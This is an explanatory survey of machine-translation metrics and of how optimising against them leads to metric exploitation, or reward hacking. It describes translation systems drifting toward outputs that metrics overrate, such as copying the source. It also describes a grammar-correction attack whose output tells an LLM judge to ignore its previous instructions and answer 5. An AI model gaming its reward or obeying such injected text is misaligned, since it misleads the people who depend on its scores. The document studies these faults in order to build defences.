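# Combining source-based and reference-based translation metrics to resist metric exploitation

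## What translation metrics read, and how they come to be optimised

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most day-to-day evaluation of machine translation uses automatic metrics, which are programs that give a translation a numerical score. Some metrics compare the translation with the original text, others compare it with an earlier human translation, and some do both. Developers also use metrics to choose between translations and to train translation systems, which can raise the score without improving the translations. One proposed defence is to combine both comparisons, so that a translation has to do well on each.

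### Source, candidate and reference

Three texts are in play. The source is the text that needs translating. The candidate is the machine's translation, the one that receives the score (many papers say "hypothesis"). The reference is a human translation of the same source, which serves as a point of comparison. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, write a metric as a function of all three:

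$$\hat{q} = M(x, h, r)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $h$ the candidate, $r$ the reference and $\hat{q}$ the estimated quality. Many metrics use only two of the three texts. A reference-based metric reads only the candidate and the reference. A source-based metric reads only the source and the candidate, which researchers usually call quality estimation (QE). A unified metric is a single model that can read all three texts together. Any metric that reads the source, with or without a reference, is source-aware. The literature uses these terms loosely. Many papers call the popular metric COMET "reference-based" because it cannot run without a reference, although it also reads the source.

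*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German sentence *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*. The paper's translation system rendered the idiom word for word and lost its meaning, producing *The outbreak came "with announcement"*. Two human translators wrote *The outbreak occurred "predictably"* and *The outbreak happened "on cue"*.

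If the translation with "predictably" is the reference, the simplest reference-based metric would count the words each candidate shares with it. The machine's sentence scores 2/5, because two of its five words ("the" and "outbreak") occur in the reference. The second human translation also shares two of its five words, so the mistake and the good translation get the same score. A source-based metric uses only the German and the English candidate, so its score depends on whether its underlying model has learned the idiom. "With announcement" lowers the score if the model has learned it, but otherwise the candidate may score well, since every German word has an English counterpart. A unified metric receives both the German idiom and the word "predictably" as input.

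A good score should track both adequacy and fluency. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) defines adequacy as the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source, and fluency as whether the output is grammatical and natural in the target language. A reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone. Adequacy depends on how the translation relates to its source, so a reference provides only indirect evidence of it, as one of many acceptable translations.

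### Lexical and learned metrics

Metrics also differ in how they turn texts into a number. A lexical metric counts shared words or characters. The best known is BLEU. For each length from one to four words, BLEU takes the proportion of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, and then forms the geometric mean of the four proportions:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

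The factor $BP$ is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of candidates that are too short. In the outbreak example, no three-word sequence matches, so $p_3$ is zero, which makes the whole product zero. For this reason, BLEU normally pools its counts over a full test set, and computing it for a single sentence requires smoothing the counts first. A second lexical metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words, so "announce" and "announced" get partial credit.

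A learned metric is a neural network that researchers train to predict the scores people give. COMET is typical. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) summarises it in one line:

$$\text{COMET}(x, h, r) = f_\theta(\text{enc}(x), \text{enc}(h), \text{enc}(r))$$

A multilingual language model, $\text{enc}$, turns each of the three texts into a vector, and a further network, $f_\theta$, maps the three vectors to a score, $\hat{y}_i$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the mean squared error, the average of $(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$, over past translations with human scores $y_i$. After training, the network scores any texts it receives without human involvement, including texts quite unlike those in its training data.

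BERTScore and YiSi belong to a middle group. They match words by the similarity of their neural representations, so a synonym can count as a match, but they are not trained on human scores. The metrics below come up most often in the literature on optimisation.

| Metric | Texts it reads | How it arrives at a score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | candidate, reference | counts shared word sequences |
| chrF | candidate, reference | counts shared character sequences |
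| BLEURT | candidate, reference | neural network trained on human scores |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi | source, candidate | neural network trained on human scores |
| COMET | source, candidate, reference | neural network trained on human scores |
| MetricX-24 | source, candidate, and a reference if there is one | neural network trained on human scores |

MetricX-24 can switch between reference-based and source-based scoring without retraining. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google's translation team used it as a source-based metric by passing in an empty reference.

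### How people score translations

Learned metrics are trained to reproduce human scores, so they depend on how those scores are collected. In the simplest protocol, direct assessment, an annotator scores a translation from 0 to 100. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), two more careful protocols have since become the de facto gold standards at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main competitions.

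The first is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which, despite its name, is a procedure for human annotators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that translation researchers use. Professional translators, with the whole document in view, highlight each error and assign it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. A "neutral" remark, which records a subjective opinion, adds nothing. If a passage is too garbled to pick out individual errors, the annotator marks it as a non-translation, which scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). If an annotator judged "with announcement" to be a major accuracy error, that sentence would score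 5. MetricX uses the same range, so lower scores are better for MetricX, while higher scores are better for most other metrics.

MQM needs trained experts, who are costly and hard to find for many languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed ESA as a cheaper protocol. The annotator marks error spans as major or minor, without categorising them, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first keeps them in view when the annotator chooses the score. In one of the paper's examples, the German translation of an English sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard turned the chard into lard and the collards into cabbages, and the annotator gave it 17. Adding up penalties counts against long passages, which collect more of them than short ones of equal quality, and the overall score avoids this problem. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar,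 Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant that shows the annotator several translations of the same document side by side and ties bands of the scale to written descriptions.

### From measuring outputs to choosing them

A translation metric can score finished translations without changing them. Its scores can also be used to choose which translation a user receives or to train a system. When a metric is used to choose a translation for a user, there is usually no human reference, because nobody has yet translated the text the user has just typed in. There are two common ways to work around this.

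QE reranking avoids references altogether. The translation system samples a set $C$ of candidates for one source sentence, a source-based metric scores each of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{h}_{QE} = \arg\max_{h \in C} M_{QE}(x, h)$$

With $N$ candidates this takes $N$ runs of the metric.

MBR decoding, for minimum Bayes risk, keeps the comparison with a reference and finds a substitute for the human one. Freitag and colleagues, in their paper on MBR, derive it in three steps. Ideally one would choose the candidate with the highest expected score over all the translations that humans might write. Nobody knows that distribution, so the translation system's own distribution takes its place. Summing over every possible sentence is also out of the question, so a finite sample stands in for the full distribution. Each sampled translation then serves as a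 pseudo-reference for the others. In the usual case the same set $C$ supplies both the candidates and the pseudo-references:

$$\hat{h}_{MBR} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{h' \in C} u(h, h')$$

The utility $u(h, h')$ is the score that a metric gives candidate $h$ when $h'$ is used as the reference. A unified metric such as COMET also takes the source as input.

Suppose the system samples three translations of the German sentence:

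- A: The outbreak came with announcement
- B: The outbreak came with warning
- C: The outbreak happened with warning

The utility in this example is a word-overlap score, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. A and B share four words, so $u = 8/10 = 0.8$. B and C also share four, which gives 0.8. A and C share three, which gives 0.6. Every sentence scores 1 against itself.

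| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

MBR decoding returns B because B is closest to the rest of the sample, as measured by the metric. If C had instead been the first human translator's sentence, *The outbreak occurred predictably*, it would have shared only two words with each of the others and come last with an average of 0.63. It could have done much better under a learned metric that recognises paraphrase.

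Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores every candidate against every pseudo-reference, so the number of metric runs grows with the square of the sample size. With 128 candidates, it needs 16,384 runs, while QE reranking needs 128. Both methods are nonetheless common. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions reranked candidates, either to produce their final output or to build training data. For example, to train TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models, Google drew 128 translations per source text from a larger model and used MetricX-24 without a reference to pick the best ones.

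### Training on a metric's score

Unlike reranking, training on a metric changes the translation system's parameters, making high-scoring translations more probable. Ordinary training raises the probability of a human translation one word at a time, without using a metric.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought the metric into neural training. Their method turns the metric into a loss $\Delta(h, r)$, for instance the negative of a sentence's BLEU score. The risk is the average loss over the translations the system might produce, each weighted by the probability $P_\theta(h \mid x)$ that the system assigns to it:

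$$R(\theta) = \sum_{h} P_\theta(h \mid x)\, \Delta(h, r)$$

Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A system that gives these candidates probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. If the probabilities shift to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83, because the best candidate now has most of the probability. Each training step samples some candidates (Shen and colleagues add the human reference to the set), computes their losses, rescales their probabilities to sum to one over the sample, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the risk. The adjustment acts only on the probabilities, so the metric can be any program that returns a number, even if it is not differentiable.

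Reinforcement learning with a metric as reward follows the same logic, and current systems based on large language models mostly take this route. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, describe the loop for a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model receives a source sentence and samples a group of $G$ translations. The reward function scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each translation, which says how far its reward $R_k$ lies above or below that of its group:

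$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If three translations receive rewards of −2, −4 and −6, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update makes the first translation more probable and the third less probable. The algorithm limits each update by clipping large changes in probability and penalising large departures from a fixed earlier version of the model.

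Any kind of metric can supply the reward. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses the lexical metric chrF directly for legal texts, and *CAT-Translate* (2026) relies mainly on MetricX-24 for Japanese and English. Liu and colleagues start from a source-based reward because they want to train on monolingual text, which has no human translation to compare with. Developers can also combine several metrics into an ensemble and use the combined score.

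### Metric exploitation

Metric exploitation is a rise in a metric's score without a matching rise in translation quality. It can happen under any of these procedures because a metric's score is true quality plus an error. Suppose one candidate translation has a quality of 80 and the metric underrates it by 1, while another has a quality of 78 and the metric overrates it by 4. The scores are 79 and 82, so the worse translation scores higher. Picking the highest score from a large sample therefore favours overrated translations as well as good ones, and training repeats that choice many thousands of times. The general term in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, which *RIVAL* (2025) describes as exploiting flaws in the reward signal, so that the learner optimises the proxy instead of the true goal.

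Exploitation takes two forms, which need different remedies. In the first, a person who knows a metric's weakness writes outputs to deceive it. The crudest tool is a fixed piece of text that earns a high score whatever the reference is, which Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a universal adversarial translation in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. An attacker could submit the same text for every sentence of a test. In the second, optimisation pushes a system's outputs towards the metric's errors without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues call these errors "holes", and one of their examples is a source-based metric that gives a high score to an output that repeats the source in its original language. The two forms can overlap. Yan and colleagues found their universal translations through minimum risk training, with no attacker involved, but an attacker could use the same text just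 as effectively.

Drift is the harder form to notice, because developers are usually tracking progress with the same metric that has become unreliable. Pombal and colleagues call the resulting distortion of evaluation metric interference. It arises when the metric used to evaluate the outputs, or a related one, also helped to shape them. Interference is direct when the metric picks the output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it influences the training data or the training objective. The usual precaution is to evaluate with a held-out metric, one that was not used to train the system or choose its outputs. *SimPOTrans* (2026), on simultaneous speech translation, uses XCOMET-XL, a relative of COMET, as the reward and adds MetricX-24 to the evaluation because the reward metric alone might overstate the gains. This precaution depends on the held-out metric not making the same mistakes as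 the metric used for optimisation.

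## The argument for combining metrics, and what each kind misses

A held-out metric can only reveal exploitation after it has happened. Developers who combine metrics hope to prevent it, by putting a second comparison into the score that selection or training acts on. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Optimisation finds outputs that a metric overrates.
2. Metrics that read different texts overrate different outputs.
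3. The merging rule lets one low score count.
4. Few outputs deceive every metric, and an optimiser does not reach them.

If all four hold, an output that one metric scores too highly gets a poor score from another. This lowers its combined score, so it ranks below an output whose high score is warranted.

### What would test each premise

Researchers can test the claim that optimisation finds overrated outputs by optimising a system against one metric, then asking people to rate its translations from before and after. If the ratings do not rise with the score, the claim holds for that metric. The universal translations that Yan and colleagues found are an extreme case of overrated outputs.

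Challenge sets are the easiest way to test whether source-based and reference-based metrics overrate different outputs. Each item pairs a good translation with a flawed one, so researchers can compare which flaws each kind of metric misses. But people choose these flaws, and an optimiser may find others that nobody thought to include. A stricter test is to take outputs that exploit one metric and score them with the others.

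Whether one metric's low score changes the result depends on how the scores are combined. In the earlier example, two candidates had true qualities of 80 and 78, and a metric gave them 79 and 82. If a second metric rates both correctly, averaging the two metrics gives 79.5 and 80, so the worse translation still wins. Taking the lower of the two scores for each candidate gives 79 and 78, so the better translation wins. Researchers can test any combining rule by giving it outputs that only one metric overrates and checking which of them still win.

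The hardest claim to test is that an optimiser will not find a bad translation that scores well on every metric. Attacks on a single metric provide little evidence for this claim, because the attacker had no reason to look for outputs that also score well on the others. Testing it requires optimising against the combined score, hard and for a long time, and then asking people to judge the results.

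### The ACES challenge sets

Much of what researchers know about the errors metrics miss comes from *ACES*, the Translation Accuracy Challenge Set (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022). It contains 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 phenomena, most of them types of accuracy error, such as a dropped phrase, a changed number, an idiom translated word for word, or a pronoun of the wrong gender. Each example has a source, a reference and two candidate translations, a flawed one and a better one that may itself be imperfect. The team wrote some examples by hand and generated many more automatically from existing datasets, so the set leans towards errors that a program can produce. WMT's *Task description* still invites researchers to submit such challenge sets and lists ACES as an example.

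The team measured each metric with a variant of Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

A pair is concordant if the metric scores the good candidate higher, and discordant otherwise, so ties count as mistakes. A metric gets a share $(1 + \tau)/2$ of the pairs right, so a τ of 0 means it gets half of them right, 0.5 means three quarters and −1 means none.

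Amrhein and colleagues compared 24 metrics from the WMT 2022 competition across all language pairs, and no metric did best in every category. The table gives τ for seven of these metrics in four categories. "Added content" means the flawed candidate contains a phrase with no counterpart in the source. "Untranslated" covers single words and whole sentences left in the source language. "Too specific" covers cases like "BMW" for "car". In the last category, the flawed candidate is in a language similar to the right one, such as Catalan instead of Spanish.

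| Metric | Reads, besides the candidate | Added content | Untranslated | Too specific | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 0.748 | 0.353 | −0.838 | 0.661 |
| chrF | reference | 0.642 | 0.781 | −0.696 | 0.691 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.880 | 0.767 | −0.110 | 0.563 |
| COMET-QE | source | −0.538 | 0.135 | 0.622 | −0.505 |
| UniTE-src | source | 0.285 | −0.462 | 0.698 | −0.417 |
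| CometKiwi | source | 0.361 | 0.230 | 0.738 | −0.359 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.333 | 0.536 | 0.690 | −0.318 |

BLEU picked the right candidate in only 8% of the "too specific" pairs, while the three source-based metrics did so in 81% to 87%. With untranslated text, the reference-based metric chrF was right 89% of the time and the source-based UniTE-src only 27%. These results support combining metrics, because each kind caught errors that the other often missed. The wrong-language results do not fit this pattern, because COMET-22 failed along with the source-based metrics even though it had a reference in the right language.

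### What reference-based metrics miss

A metric that doesn't use the source has to treat the reference as correct. If the source has "November" but the human translator wrote "August" by mistake, the metric rewards a candidate translation that repeats the error and penalizes one that gives the correct month. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in a follow-up paper also called *ACES*, point out that references are often imperfect and recommend evaluation that relies more on the source.

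Even a flawless reference can mislead, because it may specify something the source leaves open. The English sentence "The manager fired the baker" does not give the baker's sex. German has one word for a male baker (*Bäcker*) and another for a female one (*Bäckerin*), so the translator has to choose. If the reference uses *Bäckerin*, a candidate with *Bäcker* loses points for a choice the source allows.

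ACES tests the reverse case, where the source is clear and the reference drops the distinction. The German source has *Bäckerin*, the English reference has only "the baker", and the two candidates are "the female baker" and "the male baker". Both candidates fit the reference, so only the source shows which is correct. Another set uses the English word "since", which can mean "because" or "from the time that". The French or German source shows which meaning is right.

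BERTScore, which does not read the source, had a τ of 0.434 when the time meaning was correct and −0.434 when the causal meaning was correct, because it gave the time meaning the higher score more often in both cases. Over all the ambiguity sets it averaged −0.001, no better than chance. COMET-22, which does read the source, averaged 0.333, compared with 0.673 for the source-based CometKiwi. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that reference-based metrics rely too heavily on the reference, even when they could check the source.

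A second experiment supports this. The team took sentences comparing two things, such as the air in a house and in an apartment, and removed the explanatory clause from the reference. They then measured how much each metric improved when the source kept that clause. CometKiwi's τ rose by 0.338, COMET-22's by 0.190 and BERTScore's by 0.002.

Reference-based metrics also tend to reward shared words even when the meaning is wrong. One ACES set uses paraphrases that repeat nearly all the words of the reference in a different order. In one example, the reference has a man speaking in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936. The flawed candidate swaps the cities but otherwise stays close to the reference, while the good candidate gets the facts right in different words. On this set, the reference-based metrics averaged a τ of 0.05 and the source-based metrics 0.23, which means they ranked about 52%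 and 62% of pairs correctly. The source-based metrics did better but were still wrong more than a third of the time.

A separate set, on names and numbers, varies the candidates' word overlap with the reference in three steps. In one example, the reference names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, and the flawed candidate replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the easiest level, the two candidates are identical except for that name. At the hardest level, the good candidate is a free paraphrase, while the flawed one copies the reference word for word apart from the name. As the flawed candidate shares more words with the reference and the good one shares fewer, correlation falls for both kinds of metric, but much more steeply for reference-based ones.

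The choice of a single word can have the same effect. In a sentence about a dinosaur, a translation system had produced "crumbs" instead of "claws". The team corrected the error once with "claws", the word in the reference, and once with the synonym "talons". Across all examples of this type, when the good candidate used the synonym, the average τ was 0.22 lower for reference-based metrics and 0.04 higher for source-based ones. The gap was wider for words left untranslated, where using the synonym lowered the average by 0.44 for reference-based metrics and barely changed it for source-based ones.

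These comparisons favor source-based metrics. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that many ACES examples deliberately make the reference useless or misleading. The results show where a reference fails, but not how often such cases occur in ordinary translation.

### What source-based metrics miss

The input to a source-based metric typically doesn't specify which language the user wanted. If the user asked for Spanish and the system produced fluent, accurate Catalan, the metric can't detect the mistake from the source and the candidate. Each of the wrong-language pairs contains a human translation into the wrong language and a machine translation into the right one. CometKiwi failed to score the right-language translation higher in 68% of them.

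A Spanish reference solves the problem for BLEU and chrF, because Spanish and Catalan spell many words differently. It also worked for the learned metric BLEURT, which had a τ of 0.533, but not for COMET-22. Amrhein and colleagues attribute the failure to the multilingual language models inside many learned metrics, which represent the meaning of a sentence but largely discard the language it is in. Two metrics built on such models can make the same error even when their inputs differ, so averaging CometKiwi with COMET-22 would help little here.

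Copying the source text, one of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues describe, exploits the same property. The language model inside the metric produces the same vector for source and candidate, so a metric that measures their similarity treats them as a perfect match. Some source-based metrics scored the copy above the real translation almost every time. Most reference-based metrics easily detected the copy, since an untranslated sentence has little in common with the reference. Source-based metrics can avoid this weakness, however. CometKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22, both source-based, did well on whole copied sentences in 2022, and Amrhein and colleagues found that many of the source-based metrics submitted in 2023 had improved on them.

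Access to the source also does not guarantee that a metric checks its meaning carefully. On the "since" examples, COMET-QE had a τ of 0.981 when the time meaning was correct and −1.000 when the causal meaning was. It therefore scored the time meaning higher in almost every case, although the French or German source made clear which was correct. It also failed to score the good candidate higher in 77% of the added-content pairs.

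The HWTSC-TLM metric measures only fluency. It applies a language model to the candidate translation and uses neither the source nor a reference. Its overall ACES score was 7.18, slightly higher than COMET-QE's 6.80. The overall score weights the categories by severity and ranges from −29.1 to 29.1.

### Later results and majority voting

The 2025 edition by Moghe and colleagues keeps the same 36,476 examples but covers 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. The main findings held up. On the reordered paraphrases, reference-based metrics again averaged 0.05, while source-based metrics averaged 0.24. On the ambiguity sets, the best reference-based metric, XCOMET-Ensemble, scored 0.522, clearly better than COMET-22, but its source-only counterpart scored 0.662.

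The new edition also marks where each error occurs, so the team could test whether the representations inside COMET-22 could locate errors. They compared each word of the candidate with the words of the source, the reference or both, and scored the results with F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score was 4 with the source alone, 26.2 with the reference alone and 26.9 with both, so adding the source to the reference made almost no difference.

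Moghe and colleagues also asked three large language models to score translations. The best one got an overall ACES score of −0.02 with a reference and −12.0 without one. It used only seven different scores for the whole dataset, which produced many ties, and ties count as mistakes. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

All three ACES papers recommend combining metrics of different designs, since no metric performs best everywhere. In the 2023 paper, Amrhein and colleagues warn that simple strategies such as majority voting bring no significant improvement. They cite a separate 2023 study by Moghe and others for this and did not measure it on ACES.

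In a majority vote, each metric counts as one vote for the candidate it scores higher, so if only one metric detects a flaw, it is outvoted however low a score it gives. The result is therefore a reason to doubt voting, but it does not show whether a rule that gives weight to a single very low score would work better.

### Systems built to exploit grammar-correction metrics

ACES tests metrics on flaws that people selected in advance. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, instead built systems to exploit particular metrics. Their field is a close neighbour of translation, in which a program rewrites a faulty sentence without its mistakes. The faulty sentence is the source, and a source-based metric compares it with the correction. On ordinary systems, the rankings such metrics produce usually correlate with human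 rankings at above 0.9. Goto and colleagues exploited four of them as follows:

- **SOME** adds up scores for grammar, fluency and preserved meaning, but meaning has a weight of only 0.02. The team searched more than a million sentences for the one with the highest grammar and fluency scores. They then submitted it, "The weather is mild.", as the correction of every input.
- **Scribendi** gives a point if a language model finds the new sentence more probable than the old one and the two look at least 80% alike. Changing one word was usually enough. "You will be interesting in this job?" became "What will be interesting in this job?", which is no correction at all.
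- **IMPARA** scores the quality of the new sentence, provided that its vector is similar enough to that of the original. The threshold is 0.9. For the same question about a job, the team retrieved "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." from a collection of correct sentences, and it passed with a similarity of 0.902.
- **LLM judges** ask a large language model for a score from 1 to 5. The team's system output an instruction telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and answer 5.

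The team ranked these four systems together with ten real ones, including the best in the field. As a remedy, they tried an ensemble that averages each system's rank across metrics. One version used SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA. The other used direct comparisons between systems and added six versions of the LLM judge, for nine metrics.

| System built against | Its score on that metric | Best real system | Rank with three metrics (of 14) | Rank with nine metrics (of 14) |
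|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | 1.013 | 0.846 | 10 (tied) | 14 |
| Scribendi | 4,179 | 2,200 | 9 | 13 |
| IMPARA | 0.911 | 0.763 | 5 | 12 |
| LLM judges | first on five of six versions | first on one of six | 14 | 6 |

Every attack beat the best real system on the metric it targeted, except on one version of the LLM judge. The ensembles ranked a real system first, and with nine metrics, three of the four attacks ranked at the bottom. But with three metrics, the system that outputs "The weather is mild." for every input still ranked above two real systems and tied with a third.

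The system built against IMPARA shows why averaging ranks is not enough. It came first on IMPARA and second on SOME, which it was not designed to exploit, beating every real system on both. It came twelfth on Scribendi, but its average rank of 5 still put it in fifth place. If the ensemble had used each system's worst rank instead, the published scores would have placed it below nine of the ten real systems. The LLM attack remained effective against the larger ensemble because six of the nine metrics were LLM judges with the same weakness, and it came first on five of those six.

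The study has two limits as evidence for combining source-based and reference-based metrics. First, all its metrics are source-based, so it never tested adding a reference, which would probably have exposed the sentence about the weather. Second, each attack targeted a single type of metric, so the ensemble has held up only against attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Goto and colleagues note that someone could design an attack to satisfy all the metrics together, but they left that for future work.

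### Scores that are too low

Metrics can also be too harsh, which matters when a single low score can cause a translation to be rejected. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, studied this fault in BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. They made small changes to German-to-English machine translations from the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022, replacing, inserting or deleting words or altering characters. They kept the changes that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation without making the text much less fluent. This gave 102,176 altered translations. People rated a sample of them alongside the originals.

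Three metrics, three years and four attack methods gave 36 combinations to compare. In 25 of them, the metric's score fell significantly further than the human ratings did. In one example, the reference has "a large pot" and the altered translation has "a large casserole". On a common scale, COMET's score dropped by 2.44 and the human rating by 0.95.

The three metrics were sensitive to different changes. The most effective method of replacing and inserting words found a damaging change for more than 98% of translations with BERTScore and BLEURT, but for only about 20% with COMET. Deleting words worked on about half the translations with COMET, more than with the other two. Metrics therefore differ in what they underrate as well as in what they overrate, and a rule that uses the lowest score will apply the unfair penalties of every metric in the ensemble. It would have scored the casserole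 sentence no higher than COMET did, regardless of the other metrics' scores.

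## Metrics that read the source and the reference together

Averaging the scores of separate metrics has drawbacks, and so does taking the lowest score. In a unified metric, training mostly determines how the comparisons with the source and the reference are merged, since a single network learns from human scores how much weight to give each. The four best-known designs differ mainly in how they combine the source, the reference and the translation.

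### COMET: one vector per text

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built their metric on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa. COMET averages the model's word vectors into one vector for each text, $s$, $h$ and $r$, and joins six features into a single input for its scoring network:

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute difference entry by entry. For example, if $h = (0.8, 0.1)$, $s = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $r = (0.7, 0.2)$, the product of $h$ with the source is $(0.64, 0.05)$ and their difference is $(0, 0.4)$. With the reference, the product is $(0.56, 0.02)$ and the difference is $(0.1, 0.1)$. The scoring network learns from many such inputs which differences go with low human scores.

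The six features include the reference vector itself, but use the source vector only through its product with the candidate vector and its difference from it. Rei and colleagues tried adding the source vector itself to a version that predicts how much a human editor would have to change. This improved agreement with human judgments in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in Kendall's tau across those eight. They reasoned that vectors from different languages are poorly aligned, so most of the useful information comes from the reference.

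The same paper describes a ranking variant with no scoring network. It measures the distance $d_s$ from the candidate's vector to the source's and the distance $d_r$ to the reference's, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$f = \frac{2\, d_s\, d_r}{d_s + d_r}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + f}$$

To measure what the source contributes, Rei and colleagues trained this variant with and without it on translations out of English. Including the source raised τ by 0.024 to 0.051 on new translations out of English, and by 0.107 to 0.155 on translations into English. The gains into English were larger partly because the version without the source had no English text in its training data for the task.

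The ranking formula can also be exploited by copying the source. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values. If a candidate copies the source, $d_s$ is 0, so $f$ is 0 and the score is 1, the maximum, however far the copy is from the reference. A perfect match with either text is enough to get this score, so reading both does not protect against copying. The version with the scoring network, which became the usual form of COMET, does not use this fixed formula.

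### UniTE: one sequence for all three texts

COMET compresses each sentence into a vector before comparing them, so a wrong number or name can affect the score only if the vector preserves it. *UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead joins the texts into one sequence and passes it through XLM-RoBERTa. The model's attention mechanism updates each word's representation with a weighted mix of the others, so words in the candidate can interact directly with words in the source and the reference. UniTE accepts the candidate with the source, the reference, or both.

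The joint format was hard to get right. XLM-RoBERTa's original training used at most two texts at a time. When Wan and colleagues trained a plain version of the joined design, adding the source lowered its average τ on translations into English from 33.9 with the reference alone to 33.4 (multiplied by 100, as are all the UniTE figures here).

Their first remedy, regional attention, blocks some of the interactions between texts. It adds a mask $M$ to the usual attention formula:

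$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ represent the words, and $d$ is the size of the model's vectors. The mask is 0 for permitted pairs of words and minus infinity for blocked pairs, which then get zero weight. UniTE scored 34.1 with no blocking, 34.8 when the source could not draw on the candidate, and 34.6 when the candidate could not draw directly on the source. Blocking the flow from the reference to the candidate lowered the score to 33.6. Wan and colleagues suggest that when the candidate cannot draw directly on the source, the source's meaning has to pass through the reference, which helps to resolve ambiguity. This can only help where the reference has kept the source's meaning.

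Their other remedy was extra training on synthetic data before the human scores. The team collected machine translations, damaged some by dropping words or phrases, and used earlier UniTE models to label them. Both stages of training cover all three formats and minimise the sum of their errors. The resulting model did better in every format than models trained for one format only:

| Input, besides the candidate | Trained for one format | Trained on all three |
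|---|---|---|
| source | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| reference | 31.9 | 34.8 |
| source and reference | 32.6 | 35.0 |

After this training the mask no longer helped, and adding it lowered the joint score to 34.9.

The right-hand column also points to a likely reason why unified metrics rely on the reference. Adding the reference to the source raised the score by 5.0 points, but adding the source to the reference raised it by only 0.2. For a multilingual version, tested on translations into languages other than English, the corresponding gains were 6.5 and 0.5 points. On ordinary machine translations, a metric can predict human scores almost as well without the source. Training that minimises the average error therefore does little to make the network use the source, even if the source is decisive for a few unusual outputs.

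### XCOMET: three predictions and a list of errors

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, kept UniTE's three formats, but their metric runs all of them whenever a reference is available. Each run produces a score for the sentence and labels every piece of a word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. XCOMET averages the label probabilities over the three runs and groups neighbouring errors into spans. It then turns the spans into a fourth score, using penalties like those of human MQM annotation:

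$$e = n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{spans}} = \max\!\left(0, \frac{25 - e}{25}\right)$$

A translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7 and a span score of 0.72. The final score is a weighted sum of all four:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{reference}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{spans}}$$

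UniTE weights its predictions equally. Guerreiro and colleagues chose unequal weights because they gave better results, and they gave the source-only score the smallest weight. If all four scores are 0.9 and only the source-only score falls to 0.1, the final score drops to 0.81. If only the reference-only score falls to 0.1, the final score drops to 0.63. In practice the joint and span scores would probably fall with the source-only score, since both depend on the source, but a low source-only score is not enough by itself to reject a translation.

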